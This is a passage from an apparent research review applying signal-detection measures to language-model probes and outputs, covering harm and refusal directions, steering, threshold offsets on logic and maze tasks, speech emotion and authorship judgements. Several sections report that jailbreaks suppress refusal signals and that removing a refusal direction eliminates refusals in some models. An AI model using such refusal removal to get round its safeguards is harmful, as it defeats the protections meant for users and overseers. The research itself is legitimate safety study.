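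The detector's threshold is also misplaced. Its positive c for Llama 3 and Qwen2 means that it leans towards "harmless", and Zhao and colleagues note that zero may not be the best cut-off. A lower cut-off would have caught more harmful requests for Qwen2, where the 54.6% looks close to guessing, but it would also have produced some false alarms. An AUC would have measured the evidence without depending on a cut-off.

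The detector did much worse on unfamiliar material. On ToxicChat, a set of user messages to chatbots, the Qwen2 version caught 34% of unsafe messages and the Llama 3 version 32%, compared with 47% for Llama Guard 3. On a moderation data set from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version recognised 21.5% of the sexual content. That rose to 94.1% after the researchers added a small number of sexual examples to its harmful centre. A general scale of harmfulness should not need new examples for each topic. But most of the OpenAI texts are not clear requests, so the change of format may partly explain the failure.

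Zhao and colleagues also report that successful jailbreaks often lower the refusal score but leave the harm score high, although some lower both.

### Steering in opposite directions

The scores measure what a probe could recover, so Zhao and colleagues used steering to test whether the models use that information. Their harm direction is the difference between the centres for harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. Their refusal direction is the difference between the centres for refused and accepted requests at the last template token.

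Steering harmless requests with either direction caused refusals. In Llama 3, the harm direction produced a refusal rate of 94% at its best layer, and the refusal direction produced 100%. The harm direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that evidence of harm contributes to refusal but is not always enough to cause it. However, these results cannot show that the directions differ in kind, because more evidence of harm and a stronger tendency to refuse both lead to refusals.

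The reply inversion task, in which the model answers "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm, makes the two predictions differ. In Qwen2 the main results were:

| Request | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harm direction | Moves from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | Generally stays "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract harm direction | Moves from "Certainly" to "No" |
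| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | Stays "Certainly" |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the old assumption. If the refusal direction measured harm, subtracting it from a harmful request should have made the request look harmless and changed the answer to "No". Zhao and colleagues also found that subtracting the direction from harmless requests tended to produce affirmative answers. The direction seems to push towards declining or denying, whatever the question. Results were similar in Llama 3 and with other wordings of the question. The researchers had to adapt the wording to each model, however, because some models ignored the question and answered the request.

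The experiment added the harm direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template. The refusal direction had almost no effect when added to those earlier tokens alone. The comparison therefore changes both the direction and the tokens it is added to. A vector added to the final tokens acts where the network computes whether to output "Certainly" or "No", so it may make one word more likely without changing the judgement behind it.

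A second experiment partly addresses this problem. Zhao and colleagues computed harmful-minus-harmless directions at several token positions and added each one to the same tokens, those before the question. In Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the last token of the request changed the most answers, so the position a direction comes from matters even when the steered tokens stay the same.

### Attempts to repeat the steering result

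In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) applied a stricter control to the same kind of test. Steering along a harm direction at first appeared to work in two newer models, reversing 33% of answers in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the Llama test on 100 items, comparing the harm direction with 20 random directions of the same length. The steering vectors were either half as long as the activations or equally long.

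The harm direction reversed no answers at either strength. It consistently shifted the answer margin towards "safe", although it is supposed to add evidence of harm. Random directions reversed many answers, with a 95th-percentile rate of 61% at half strength and 83% at full strength. They did so by moving the margins towards zero, where a small disturbance is enough to change the answer. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the Llama result does not reproduce under this control, and has not run the control on Qwen2.5 14B.

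This weakens the inversion result of Zhao and colleagues without refuting it. Both of their successes with the harm direction reversed the model's original answer, which a large enough disturbance could also do. Their comparison, the refusal direction, left most answers unchanged, so at least some vectors of meaningful size do not reverse them. But they steered the refusal direction at different tokens, so it is a poor substitute for a random direction of equal length at the same place. They also used different models from the one in which the control failed. A better test would measure how adding and subtracting the harm direction each shift the answer margin, and check that the shifts have opposite signs and are larger than those from random directions.

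In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) adapted the inversion task to 11 categories of harm in three models. They used closely matched pairs, such as a plan for secretly growing cannabis indoors and the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. For each category, they computed a harm direction and removed the part it shared with a general harm direction, leaving only what was specific to the category.

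In Qwen2.5 7B, the part specific to hate, harassment and violence raised "Certainly" answers to harmless requests by 60.6 percentage points but produced refusals in only 1.0% of cases. The part specific to illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by 5.1 points and produced refusals in 7.1% of cases. A large change in the harm judgement can leave refusal almost unchanged, as the view predicts. Across categories, though, the two effects usually rose together, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.94. Park and colleagues also steered more tokens when measuring refusal than when measuring harm judgements, and they did not compare either effect with that of random directions.

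### How moral content and refusal form in training

If evidence and refusal are separate, they might also arise at different points in training. Reblitz-Richardson tested this on OLMo-3 7B, whose developer releases checkpoints saved during training. The study tracks moral content using three directions, each computed by contrasting moral and neutral texts from a different data set. In one pair, the moral text describes a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist, and the neutral text describes a driver who slows down behind a cyclist.

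The moral directions formed early in pretraining. After 1,000 steps, their cosine similarity with the final pretrained version was 0.869, and it reached 0.999 by the end. Fine-tuning on example conversations then rotated them by about 40 degrees, but the later preference training and reinforcement learning barely moved them. A probe for moral content was perfectly accurate at all 25 points that Reblitz-Richardson examined.

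Most of the refusal direction, by contrast, seems to be a product of post-training. Reblitz-Richardson applied the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests to the pretrained model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, and compared the resulting direction with the finished assistant's refusal direction. The cosine between the two directions was 0.155, about twice what a suitable random comparison would give. It stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 saved copies from the last stage of pretraining, even though the pretrained direction itself was becoming stable.

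This fits a model that learns about right and wrong from text and acquires refusal later. However, the moral directions come from stories and everyday judgements, while the evidence that matters for refusal is the harmfulness of a request, so the comparison does not show when the harm direction formed. The early refusal direction may also capture harm or wording instead of refusal, because it comes from contrasting harmful and harmless requests in a pretrained model, which has no settled habit of refusing. If so, the low cosine could mean that post-training added a decision to a representation of harm that already existed.

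### What refusal depends on in OLMo-3

The exchange experiment mentioned in the previous section used pairs of requests, such as one for a plan to embezzle an employer's funds and one for a plan to manage them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson ran the model on one request while substituting activations from the other, then measured how far the activation at the last template position moved along the refusal direction and along a second direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements.

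Exchanging the whole activation gives the full effect. Exchanging only its component along k moral directions gives a partial effect, and the ratio between them is

R(k) = effect of exchanging k moral directions / effect of exchanging everything

An R near 1 would mean that those directions carry almost everything that matters for the outcome. Over 42 pairs, 23 from an original run and 19 from a replication, Reblitz-Richardson obtained these refusal ratios, alongside the ratios for moral judgement:

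| Moral directions exchanged | R for refusal | R for moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Random directions had almost no effect. The effect on moral judgement grew with the number of moral directions exchanged, but the effect on refusal stopped growing at three. Exchanging a single harm direction gave an R of 0.33 for refusal, at least as much as exchanging 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and depends little on the model's wider moral knowledge.

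Moral judgement and refusal come from the same model, so the contrast between them shows that the moral content was available and affected one decision much more than the other. The harm direction does influence refusal, but an R of 0.33 means that two thirds of the effect on refusal did not pass through it. That two thirds could come from evidence of harm that other directions carry, such as the category-specific parts in the work of Park and colleagues, or from differences in wording within each pair.

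The sample is also too small to settle the main comparison. A direct estimate of how much more the moral directions contributed to judgement than to refusal was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs. The 19 new pairs were inconclusive on their own. The difference is also smaller at layer 12, an earlier layer, where the ratios were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement.

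The experiment measures movement along the refusal direction rather than actual refusals. OLMo-3 refused at most about 17% of the requests in a test that graded them by harmful intent, which left little behaviour to change. The refusal direction also does not always control behaviour in a simple way. When Reblitz-Richardson removed it from one layer of OLMo-3, the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 62% to 78%. Of these, 33 changed from accepted to refused and 17 changed the other way, while removing random directions changed none. However, building the removal into the model's weights eliminated refusals on a similar test.

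A related test raises some doubt about how separate moral judgement and refusal are. Removing the moral judgement direction from the same layer raised the refusal rate from 62% to 74%: 12 requests changed from accepted to refused, and none changed the other way. Removing the refusal direction had no detectable effect on moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether moral judgement influences refusal here or whether the removed direction was just close to the mechanism that produces refusal.

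### Four models with different patterns

In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the other three models in the study, refusal draws on moral content more broadly than in OLMo-3. The moral directions carried 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on moral judgement, while the harm direction alone carried 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgement from 75% to 60%, while random removals of the same size left it at about 75%. Evidence and decision are therefore harder to separate in Llama than in OLMo-3.

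Qwen2.5 7B falls between them. Its moral directions carried 0.54 of the effect on refusal, and its harm direction carried 0.38. Reblitz-Richardson had only 19 pairs, too few to determine whether refusal depended on moral content as broadly as moral judgement did.

The fourth model, GPT-OSS 20B, writes out a chain of reasoning before it replies. Reblitz-Richardson measured how well harmful and harmless requests separated at the last token of the request and found a d' of 5.01. Under the equal-variance assumption, this corresponds to an AUC of 0.9998, and a threshold halfway between the classes would misclassify about 0.6% of each. Gupta and Tanwisuth's 13 models averaged a d' of about 2.4, computed from their refusals. The two figures come from different models and different requests, so the difference may not mean that models lose a great deal of evidence between the request and the reply.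 If the GPT-OSS requests were easier to tell apart, that alone would raise d'.

A high d' also does not show whether the model uses the evidence. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the exchange experiment on GPT-OSS and describes the link between harm and refusal in that model as correlational. The study did find that the model's reasoning can overturn its initial response. Inserting an argument that a harmless request was dangerous made the model refuse in all seven cases. Arguments that a harmful request was acceptable changed six of ten refusals, and five of ten in a repeat. A probe at the end of the request would miss whatever the reasoning adds in a model like this.

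These differences also limit how far the 2024 result generalizes. Removing one direction eliminated refusals in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, but in Llama 3.1 it only reduced the refusal rate from 90% to 47.5%. In GPT-OSS, the most effective direction that left the text coherent changed just 4% of refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal. Refusals on safety grounds lay closer to one another than to refusals where the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. Since models decline some requests for reasons unrelated to harm, a direction that covers all refusals could not measure harm alone.

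### Where the threshold fits in

Even if all these models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, that doesn't isolate the threshold, because more evidence and a lower threshold can both move a request along the refusal direction. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to change how readily the model refuses while keeping the evidence fixed. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Reblitz-Richardson set out to do this.

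One of the simpler measurements by Zhao and colleagues does keep the evidence fixed, at least at one position. When they left out the template tokens after a request, refusals of harmful requests fell by 15 to 37 percentage points. Information flows only forward through the text, so omitting those tokens could not have changed the activation at the last token of the request. Any evidence in that activation was therefore the same in both conditions, and the difference in refusals must have arisen later.

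Either a higher threshold or poorer use of the same evidence would explain the drop. The false-alarm rate, which is how often the model refuses harmless requests, would help to distinguish them. If only the threshold had risen, this rate would have fallen too, by an amount that left d' unchanged. Zhao and colleagues report the comparison only for harmful requests. Models almost never refuse ordinary harmless requests, so testing those would not have helped much, but testing harmless requests that sound harmful, like those in XSTest, might have.

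Their grouping result also limits how much a threshold could explain. If a model refused a request whenever the harm score at its last token exceeded one fixed cut-off, every refused request would score higher than every accepted one. But among the requests that the models handled wrongly, refused harmless requests scored lower on average than accepted harmful ones, so no single cut-off on that score could produce both kinds of error.

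Something besides the harm score must therefore affect the decision. Alarming words might trigger refusals without raising the score, as the XSTest questions suggest. The network might also use evidence that the score leaves out, or require more evidence for some topics than for others. The accepted requests from Sorry-Bench could reflect a threshold that varies by topic, since models often answer whole categories of harmful request in that collection. But the models would also accept these requests if post-training had never taught them to refuse those categories.

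## The view that the evidence reaches the output and meets a misplaced threshold

When a model represents the harm in a request but answers it anyway, the explanation may not require two separate representations. The evidence could reach the output intact but fall short of a threshold that is set too high. This can easily look like a deeper fault, as a medical example in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) shows. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous cases from benign ones with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's written replies detected only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behavior.

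Those two figures measure different things because a hit rate, unlike an AUC, depends on a threshold. An AUC of 0.982 corresponds to a d' of about 3.0. Even if all of that sensitivity reached the output, the model would detect only 45% of hazards with a threshold strict enough to hold false alarms to 0.1%.

### A model that always answers "yes"

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli make the most detailed case for this view in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They used 600 logic problems, built from 30 forms of argument in 20 subject areas. For each problem they paired the true conclusion with a false one that differed by a single edit, usually a negation. They then prompted a model for a one-word answer on whether each of the 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises.

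Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" every time. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 100%, so its accuracy was exactly 50% and its answers give no finite d'.

A linear probe on the model's activations reached an AUC of 0.964 on forms of argument absent from the probe's training data. The AUC rose with depth, from at most 0.60 through layer 4 to about 0.95 from layer 16 onwards. Classifiers given only the text did worse, although part of the probe's success came from the wording of the conclusion.

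Villuri and colleagues also measured the answer margin, which ranked true conclusions above false ones with an AUC of 0.887 without any training. Most of the evidence had therefore reached the output. It can look hidden because "yes" always scored higher than "no": all 1,200 margins were positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

Those standard deviations describe all the margins pooled. In units of d', and assuming equal variances, the criterion c is about −6. On average, true conclusions lie 6.9 units above the threshold and false ones 5.2, so fewer than one false conclusion in a million would get a "no".

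### Why the answer depends on one number

The output layer stores a vector of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the product of its weights with the final activation h. The answer margin is therefore

m = w_yes · h − w_no · h = (w_yes − w_no) · h

If the software allows only "yes" and "no", the choice depends only on the final activation's position along w_yes − w_no. In effect, the output layer is a linear probe with that direction and a cut-off of zero. Evidence at right angles to this direction cannot affect the choice, and evidence along it can do so only if some inputs have margins above the cut-off and others below.

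Information can only be lost on the way from the final activation to the margin and from the margin to the answer. When the answers are uninformative, Villuri and colleagues compare the probe with the margin to find out where the loss occurred:

| Diagnosis | Probe AUC | Margin AUC | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Misalignment | High | Near 0.5 | Reading the internal activations |
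| Absence | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither of these |

Real models can have more than one fault. In Qwen3-0.6B, d' was 1.72 along the model's own output direction and 2.28 along the probe's, so the output kept three quarters of the separation. The output direction was somewhat misaligned, but this could not explain why accuracy was at chance. In Qwen3-4B, d' was 3.74 along both directions, although the cosine between the output direction and the difference of class means was only 0.26.

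Whether researchers conclude that the evidence is absent depends on the probe they use. A low probe AUC shows that a linear classifier detected little at the layers and tokens they tried, but another kind of probe might detect more.

### A task designed to leave nothing to find

Villuri and colleagues also tried a task that small models can barely do, to check that their method does not find hidden evidence everywhere. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model has to judge whether a proposed final position is correct. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths with the same number of moves, so the proposed position alone did not indicate whether it was correct. A probe given only that position had an AUC of 0.500.

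Qwen3-0.6B again answered "yes" to everything. The last column below gives the accuracy that the best threshold on the margin would achieve, calculated from the margin AUC assuming equal variances.

| Task | Probe AUC | Margin AUC | Best accuracy from the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.964 | 0.887 | 80% |
| Maze, 2–3 moves | 0.704 | 0.587 | 56% |
| Maze, 4–6 moves | 0.581 | 0.538 | 53% |

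On the longer paths neither measure found much, and the diagnosis was absence. The method can therefore return a negative result.

The threshold account fits the results on shorter paths less well. Villuri and colleagues describe them as a miniature version of the logic result, but the two results differ in how much of the failure comes from lost evidence and how much from a misplaced threshold. On the shorter paths, the probe's AUC corresponds to a d' of 0.76 and the margin's to 0.31, so more than half of the separation was lost before the threshold was applied. Moving the threshold would barely help. In the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the margin AUC on the maze task was 0.799, and a better threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

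### Repairing the answers with one number

If a misplaced threshold is the main fault on the logic task, subtracting a constant from every margin should repair the answers. Villuri and colleagues chose the constant using 29 forms of argument and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each form. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. A d' of 1.72 with the threshold at the midpoint predicts 80.5%, so the correction recovered essentially all the accuracy available from the margin. Subtracting the median margin worked equally well and requires no labels, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions are true.

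Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The mean margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The margin AUC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples seem to have moved the threshold more than they taught the model logic. They didn't shift every margin equally, though, and many conclusions changed places in the ranking (the rank correlation between the margins with and without examples was 0.79).

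Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins could have reached that accuracy, so the reasoning probably produced new evidence.

The larger models needed little threshold correction. Qwen3-4B was already right 92.3% of the time when it had to choose between "yes" and "no", and moving its threshold barely improved its accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 94.3% on the forced choice but only 84.8% when it could reply freely. This drop occurred because 113 of its 1,200 free replies contained neither word, not because of a misplaced threshold.

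Post-training does not seem to have created the offset either. The pretrained 0.6B model already had a mean margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, while the pretrained 4B model was close to neutral.

### Ninety ways of asking

Accuracy should also vary with the offset across different wordings of the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families with three phrasings of the question, four sets of answer labels and two orders for the options. Across the 90 configurations with meaningful labels, such as "yes" and "no", the size of the offset and accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.93.

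Some of that correlation follows from arithmetic. With an offset of two standard deviations, even a model with a d' of 3.5 would be right only 51% of the time. The more informative result is that the margin AUC usually changed much less than accuracy did. In Qwen3-4B, choosing a new threshold for each prompt reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 0.107 to 0.022, so most of that model's sensitivity to wording came from the threshold. SmolLM2, the weakest of the five, fits this pattern less well. Its margin AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.82, so the wording also changed how it ranked the items.

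A threshold chosen for one phrasing worked only partly for another. Accuracy was 77% to 83% when the two phrasings had similar offsets, and 63% to 75% when the offsets differed by about two standard deviations. This agrees with *Represented but misread* (2026), which treats the criterion as a property of the model and its prompt together. Probes have a similar weakness. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) reports that a trained readout can rank cases well but still need a new threshold for new scenarios.

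The other 30 configurations used arbitrary symbols, such as "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one order of the options, the margin AUC of Qwen3-4B fell to 0.03, an almost perfect ranking in the wrong direction. Moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50%. None of the three diagnoses quite fits this failure, because the margin AUC was neither high nor near 0.5.

### A bias towards a word

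The offset in the 0.6B model looks more like a preference for an answer word (b in the notation used earlier for reversed questions) than a threshold on the evidence (τ). When Villuri and colleagues negated the question, so that "yes" meant the conclusion did not follow, the model still mostly answered "yes". A model that was only lenient towards weak arguments would have switched to "no". Under a single prompt, a word preference and a lenient threshold have the same effect, and subtracting a constant corrects either.

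Larger models have such biases too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others strongly favour "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separated the verdict, the answer word and the order of the options in ten frontier models, using 1.35 million trials. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the response, but an evaluator who saw only the answers could have mistaken these biases for moral positions.

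All the models in the logic and maze experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and both tasks were synthetic. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), where models judged solutions to mathematics problems, Gemma 3 12B showed a milder form of the same loss. The AUC was 0.848 for its probability of answering "yes" and 0.703 for its yes-or-no verdicts. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 0.873 and 0.582. A probe of Qwen2.5 with an AUC of 0.87 would therefore do much better than the model's verdicts but no better than the probability the model already outputs.

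Villuri and colleagues also did not change activations. They applied their correction to the output logits, so they showed that a different cut-off would correct the answers but did not show how the network produces the offset. Refusals would be harder to correct this way because they have no single margin.

### Three possible answers

With three possible answers there are two independent differences between the scores, so a correction needs two constants. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, tested this on logic questions whose answers were "true", "false" or "unknown" in equal numbers. Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 questions. For one question whose correct answer was "true", the scores were:

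| Answer | Original score | Constant | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | −5.89 | +3.25 | −2.64 |
| False | −6.18 | +1.55 | −4.63 |
| Unknown | −3.49 | 0 | −3.49 |

Yan and colleagues used the same constants for every question, choosing them on separate, unlabelled questions so that the model would give each answer equally often. This raised accuracy from 33.3% to 60.2%. On ProofWriter, a set of reasoning problems in ordinary language, accuracy rose from 33.4% to 67.8%, and 25 unlabelled questions were enough for nearly all of the gain. Making the three answers equally common would not by itself raise accuracy above chance, so the original scores must have contained evidence about individual questions.

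A probe at the position where the answer begins was right 83.0% of the time on the first test. Correcting with the two constants closed only a little over half of the gap between chance and the probe's accuracy. The correction also failed to help two Pythia models, and it requires the researcher to know in advance how common each answer is.

### Two gaps in speech models

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, measured how much a better decision rule could recover. They played recordings of actors to five models and asked whether the speaker was happy, sad, angry or neutral, with a letter for each option. The recordings came from two collections, CREMA-D and VESUS, giving ten combinations of model and data.

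They compared the accuracy of the model's answers with that of two linear classifiers. One classifier saw only the differences between the logits of the four letters, and the other saw the whole activation from which the model computed those logits. The improvement from the model's own rule to the first classifier is the *decision-rule gap*. The further improvement from the first classifier to the second is the *readout-coverage gap*, which reflects evidence that the four logits do not express. Four of the ten results show how much the balance varies:

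| Model and recordings | Model's answers | Classifier on logits | Classifier on activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, CREMA-D | 52.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Kimi-Audio, VESUS | 37.0% | 41.0% | 66.8% |
| Phi-4-MM, CREMA-D | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |

A better decision rule for the existing logits would recover most of the loss for Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D but little for Phi-4-MM. Across all ten combinations, the decision-rule gap averaged 9.7 percentage points and the readout-coverage gap 18.1, so about two thirds of the shortfall arose before the final choice.

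Even the decision-rule gap involves more than thresholds, because the classifier could reweight the logits as well as shift them. When Peng and Nuchged only added a constant to each logit, chosen without labels, accuracy improved in all ten cases, closing between 27% and 87% of the gap.

The readout-coverage gap may arise partly because the classifier on the full activation had thousands of inputs, while the one on the logits had three. To see whether the models used the extra information, Peng and Nuchged took pairs of recordings with the same speaker and words but different emotions, and replaced part of one activation with the corresponding part of the other. Replacing the part that determines the option logits changed the answer up to 36 percentage points more often than a random replacement did. They also replaced four directions outside that part, selected because they carried information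 about emotion. This never raised the figure by more than 2.1 points, so the information in those directions had little influence on the answers.

### Errors that probes detect and confidence misses

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found a large difference between probes and outputs that may or may not be a threshold effect. They gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems in which an earlier answer in the conversation was sometimes wrong. A probe distinguished corrupted conversations from clean ones with an AUC of about 0.99, and with AUCs above 0.91 on kinds of error that were missing from its training data.

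The models' outputs gave little sign of this. Measures of uncertainty in the next-token probabilities, such as entropy, had AUCs of at most 0.694. The models almost never expressed doubt in words. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the models nearly always gave one of two extreme values, and their error rates were similar at both.

The models may have had strong evidence of an error but a high threshold for mentioning it. However, uncertainty about the next word is not the same as evidence that an earlier step is wrong, and a model can be quite sure how to continue from a false number. To apply the three diagnoses, a researcher would have to ask the model whether the earlier answer was correct and measure the margin between "yes" and "no". A high AUC for that margin would point to miscalibration, and an AUC near 0.5 would point to misalignment.

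The same probe could not predict which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.53. It had learned to give every corrupted problem a high score, so there was little reason to expect its scores to rank them by outcome. Goel and colleagues also had models redo the corrupted step. The share of problems that set off the probe fell from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not improve to match. Even a nearly perfect detector of errors in the context may therefore be a poor predictor of what the model will do next.

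### Temperature and the criterion

Software can also change a model's choices through the temperature, T, which controls how random they are. The software divides every logit by T before the softmax, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. The logits themselves don't change, so temperature might seem to work like a reward that moves a person's criterion without affecting what they perceive.

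Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested that analogy on 168,000 answers that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave to factual questions. The evidence score was the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, and Cacioli measured by AUC how well it separated correct from incorrect answers. If temperature moved only the criterion, the AUC should have stayed constant.

AUC rose in every combination of model and data set, by between 0.071 and 0.146 as the temperature T went from 0.1 to 2.0. The criterion c also moved. In the pretrained Llama 3 8B, it went from −2.51 to −1.43 on one set of questions, while the share of correct answers fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. The higher AUC clearly did not reflect more knowledge in the model. Temperature affects which answer the model writes, so each setting produced a different set of answers to score, whereas offering a monkey a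 reward does not change the stripes on the screen.

For a choice between "yes" and "no", the analogy fails for a simpler reason. A model that samples its answer says "yes" with probability

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

which is one half at m = 0 whatever the value of T. Temperature makes the choice more or less random around the same threshold, so it could not correct an offset like the one in Qwen3-0.6B.

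Cacioli also compared the pretrained Llama 3 8B with its instruction-tuned version. Their sensitivities, measured with a variant of d' that allows for unequal variances (d_a), differed by only 0.055, while their criteria differed by 0.48. Cacioli interprets this as evidence that instruction tuning mainly changed how readily the model responds. A system prompt that asked for caution instead lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25 and moved the criterion c by no more than 0.11, whereas in Gupta and Tanwisuth's work on refusals, prompts mostly changed c.

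These values of c are hard to interpret as thresholds inside a model, because the models never decided whether their own answers were correct. Cacioli divided the range of log-probabilities into bins and treated the boundaries as cut-offs, so c describes where the scores lie relative to those boundaries. In a follow-up, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), Cacioli acknowledges that open-ended questions involve no two-way decision of this kind and does not estimate a criterion.

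The follow-up also corrected errors by the automated scorer, which had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, often because the answer was part of a longer sentence. In the first paper, Mistral 7B appeared more sensitive than the instruction-tuned Llama 3, with a d_a of 1.97 against 1.39. With corrected labels and a different binning method, Mistral 7B appeared less sensitive, with a d_a of 1.12 against Llama 3's 1.35.

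The first paper also found that scores varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones in all three models. In the follow-up, the pretrained Llama 3 showed the opposite pattern even with the old labels, so the change probably came from the new bins.

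## The view that the evidence is represented but read out wrongly

A misplaced threshold can reduce a model's accuracy to chance, but it cannot change how the model's scores rank the inputs, because moving the threshold shifts every answer margin by the same amount. If positive cases tend to score below negative ones, giving an AUC below 0.5 and a negative d', the cause must be something other than the threshold.

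The algebra is short. If a model's margin is m = w · h + b, the mean margins of the two classes differ by

w · (μ₁ − μ₀)

The constant b cancels, so it cannot affect the sign. The difference is negative when the angle between w and the difference between the class means is more than 90 degrees. A probe can use another direction, so it may separate the classes well on the same activations that the model reads out with the wrong sign.

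The distinction matters when choosing a repair. Moving the threshold greatly improved Qwen3-0.6B's answers to the logic problems. For a model that also gives one answer to everything but has a d' of −1, moving the threshold to the midpoint would lower accuracy from 50% to 31%.

The argument holds for graded margins but not always for yes-or-no answers. In the earlier example of unequal variances, harmful requests scored higher on average but varied twice as much as harmless ones. A threshold at −3, far below both means, gives a hit rate of 99.4% and a false-alarm rate of 99.9%. The usual formula gives a d' of −0.5 from these rates, even though harmful requests usually score higher than harmless ones.

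The argument also assumes one threshold for all inputs. If a model's threshold for calling a text AI-written were higher for informal texts, AI chat messages could get lower margins than human ones. But a threshold that depends on style is hard to tell apart from a readout that treats informal style as evidence of a human author, because both lower the margin for the same texts.

### Judging who wrote a text

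In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock looked for below-chance sensitivity in six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and in their post-trained versions. The models had to judge whether a German text came from a human or an AI. All the clues are in the text, so a wrong answer cannot be due to a missing fact.

The three collections were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 passages from newspaper articles, and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Laubrock took the log-probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human) as the margin, averaged it over both orders of the two options, and computed d' from its AUC. The probes used activations at the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the network. The table gives the median d' across models, with the range in brackets.

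| Texts | Probes | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 (0.95 to 1.80) | −0.22 (−0.68 to −0.05) | −0.71 (−0.81 to 0.28) |
| Newspaper passages | 2.66 (1.65 to 3.14) | 0.03 (−0.36 to 0.60) | −0.21 (−1.01 to 0.07) |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 (2.36 to 3.73) | 0.22 (−0.12 to 1.64) | −0.03 (−0.49 to 0.68) |

The probes separated the classes well in every model, but most of the answers were near chance or below it. The lowest value in the table, −1.01, is for the post-trained Qwen3 8B. It corresponds to an AUC of 0.24, so the human passage received the higher score for "AI" in about three quarters of comparisons.

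Post-training lowered d' by an average of 0.34 across the six model families, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The average fall was 0.29 when two more wordings of the prompt were included. Individual results were much less stable, and d' fell under all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. Where developers had released intermediate versions, most of the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. In Apertus 1.5, d' on the textbook summaries fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at that stage and then stayed near zero.

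Adding sixteen labelled texts to the prompt raised d' on the chats in 8 of 11 model conditions, so the examples improved the ordering itself, whereas in the logic experiment of Villuri and colleagues, worked examples mostly moved the threshold. The examples did not remove the effect of post-training, because the post-trained model still had a lower d' than its base model in all five comparisons after both saw the same examples.

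Laubrock also examined which properties of the chats correlated with the models' answers. Most post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and low readability as signs of AI. But in these chats, the human messages had more long words and adjectives, and the AI messages had more verbs and adverbs. This may be because the models had learned an outdated picture of AI writing as formal and elaborate. OLMo 2 is an exception, because fine-tuning led it to weight the same properties in roughly the correct direction.

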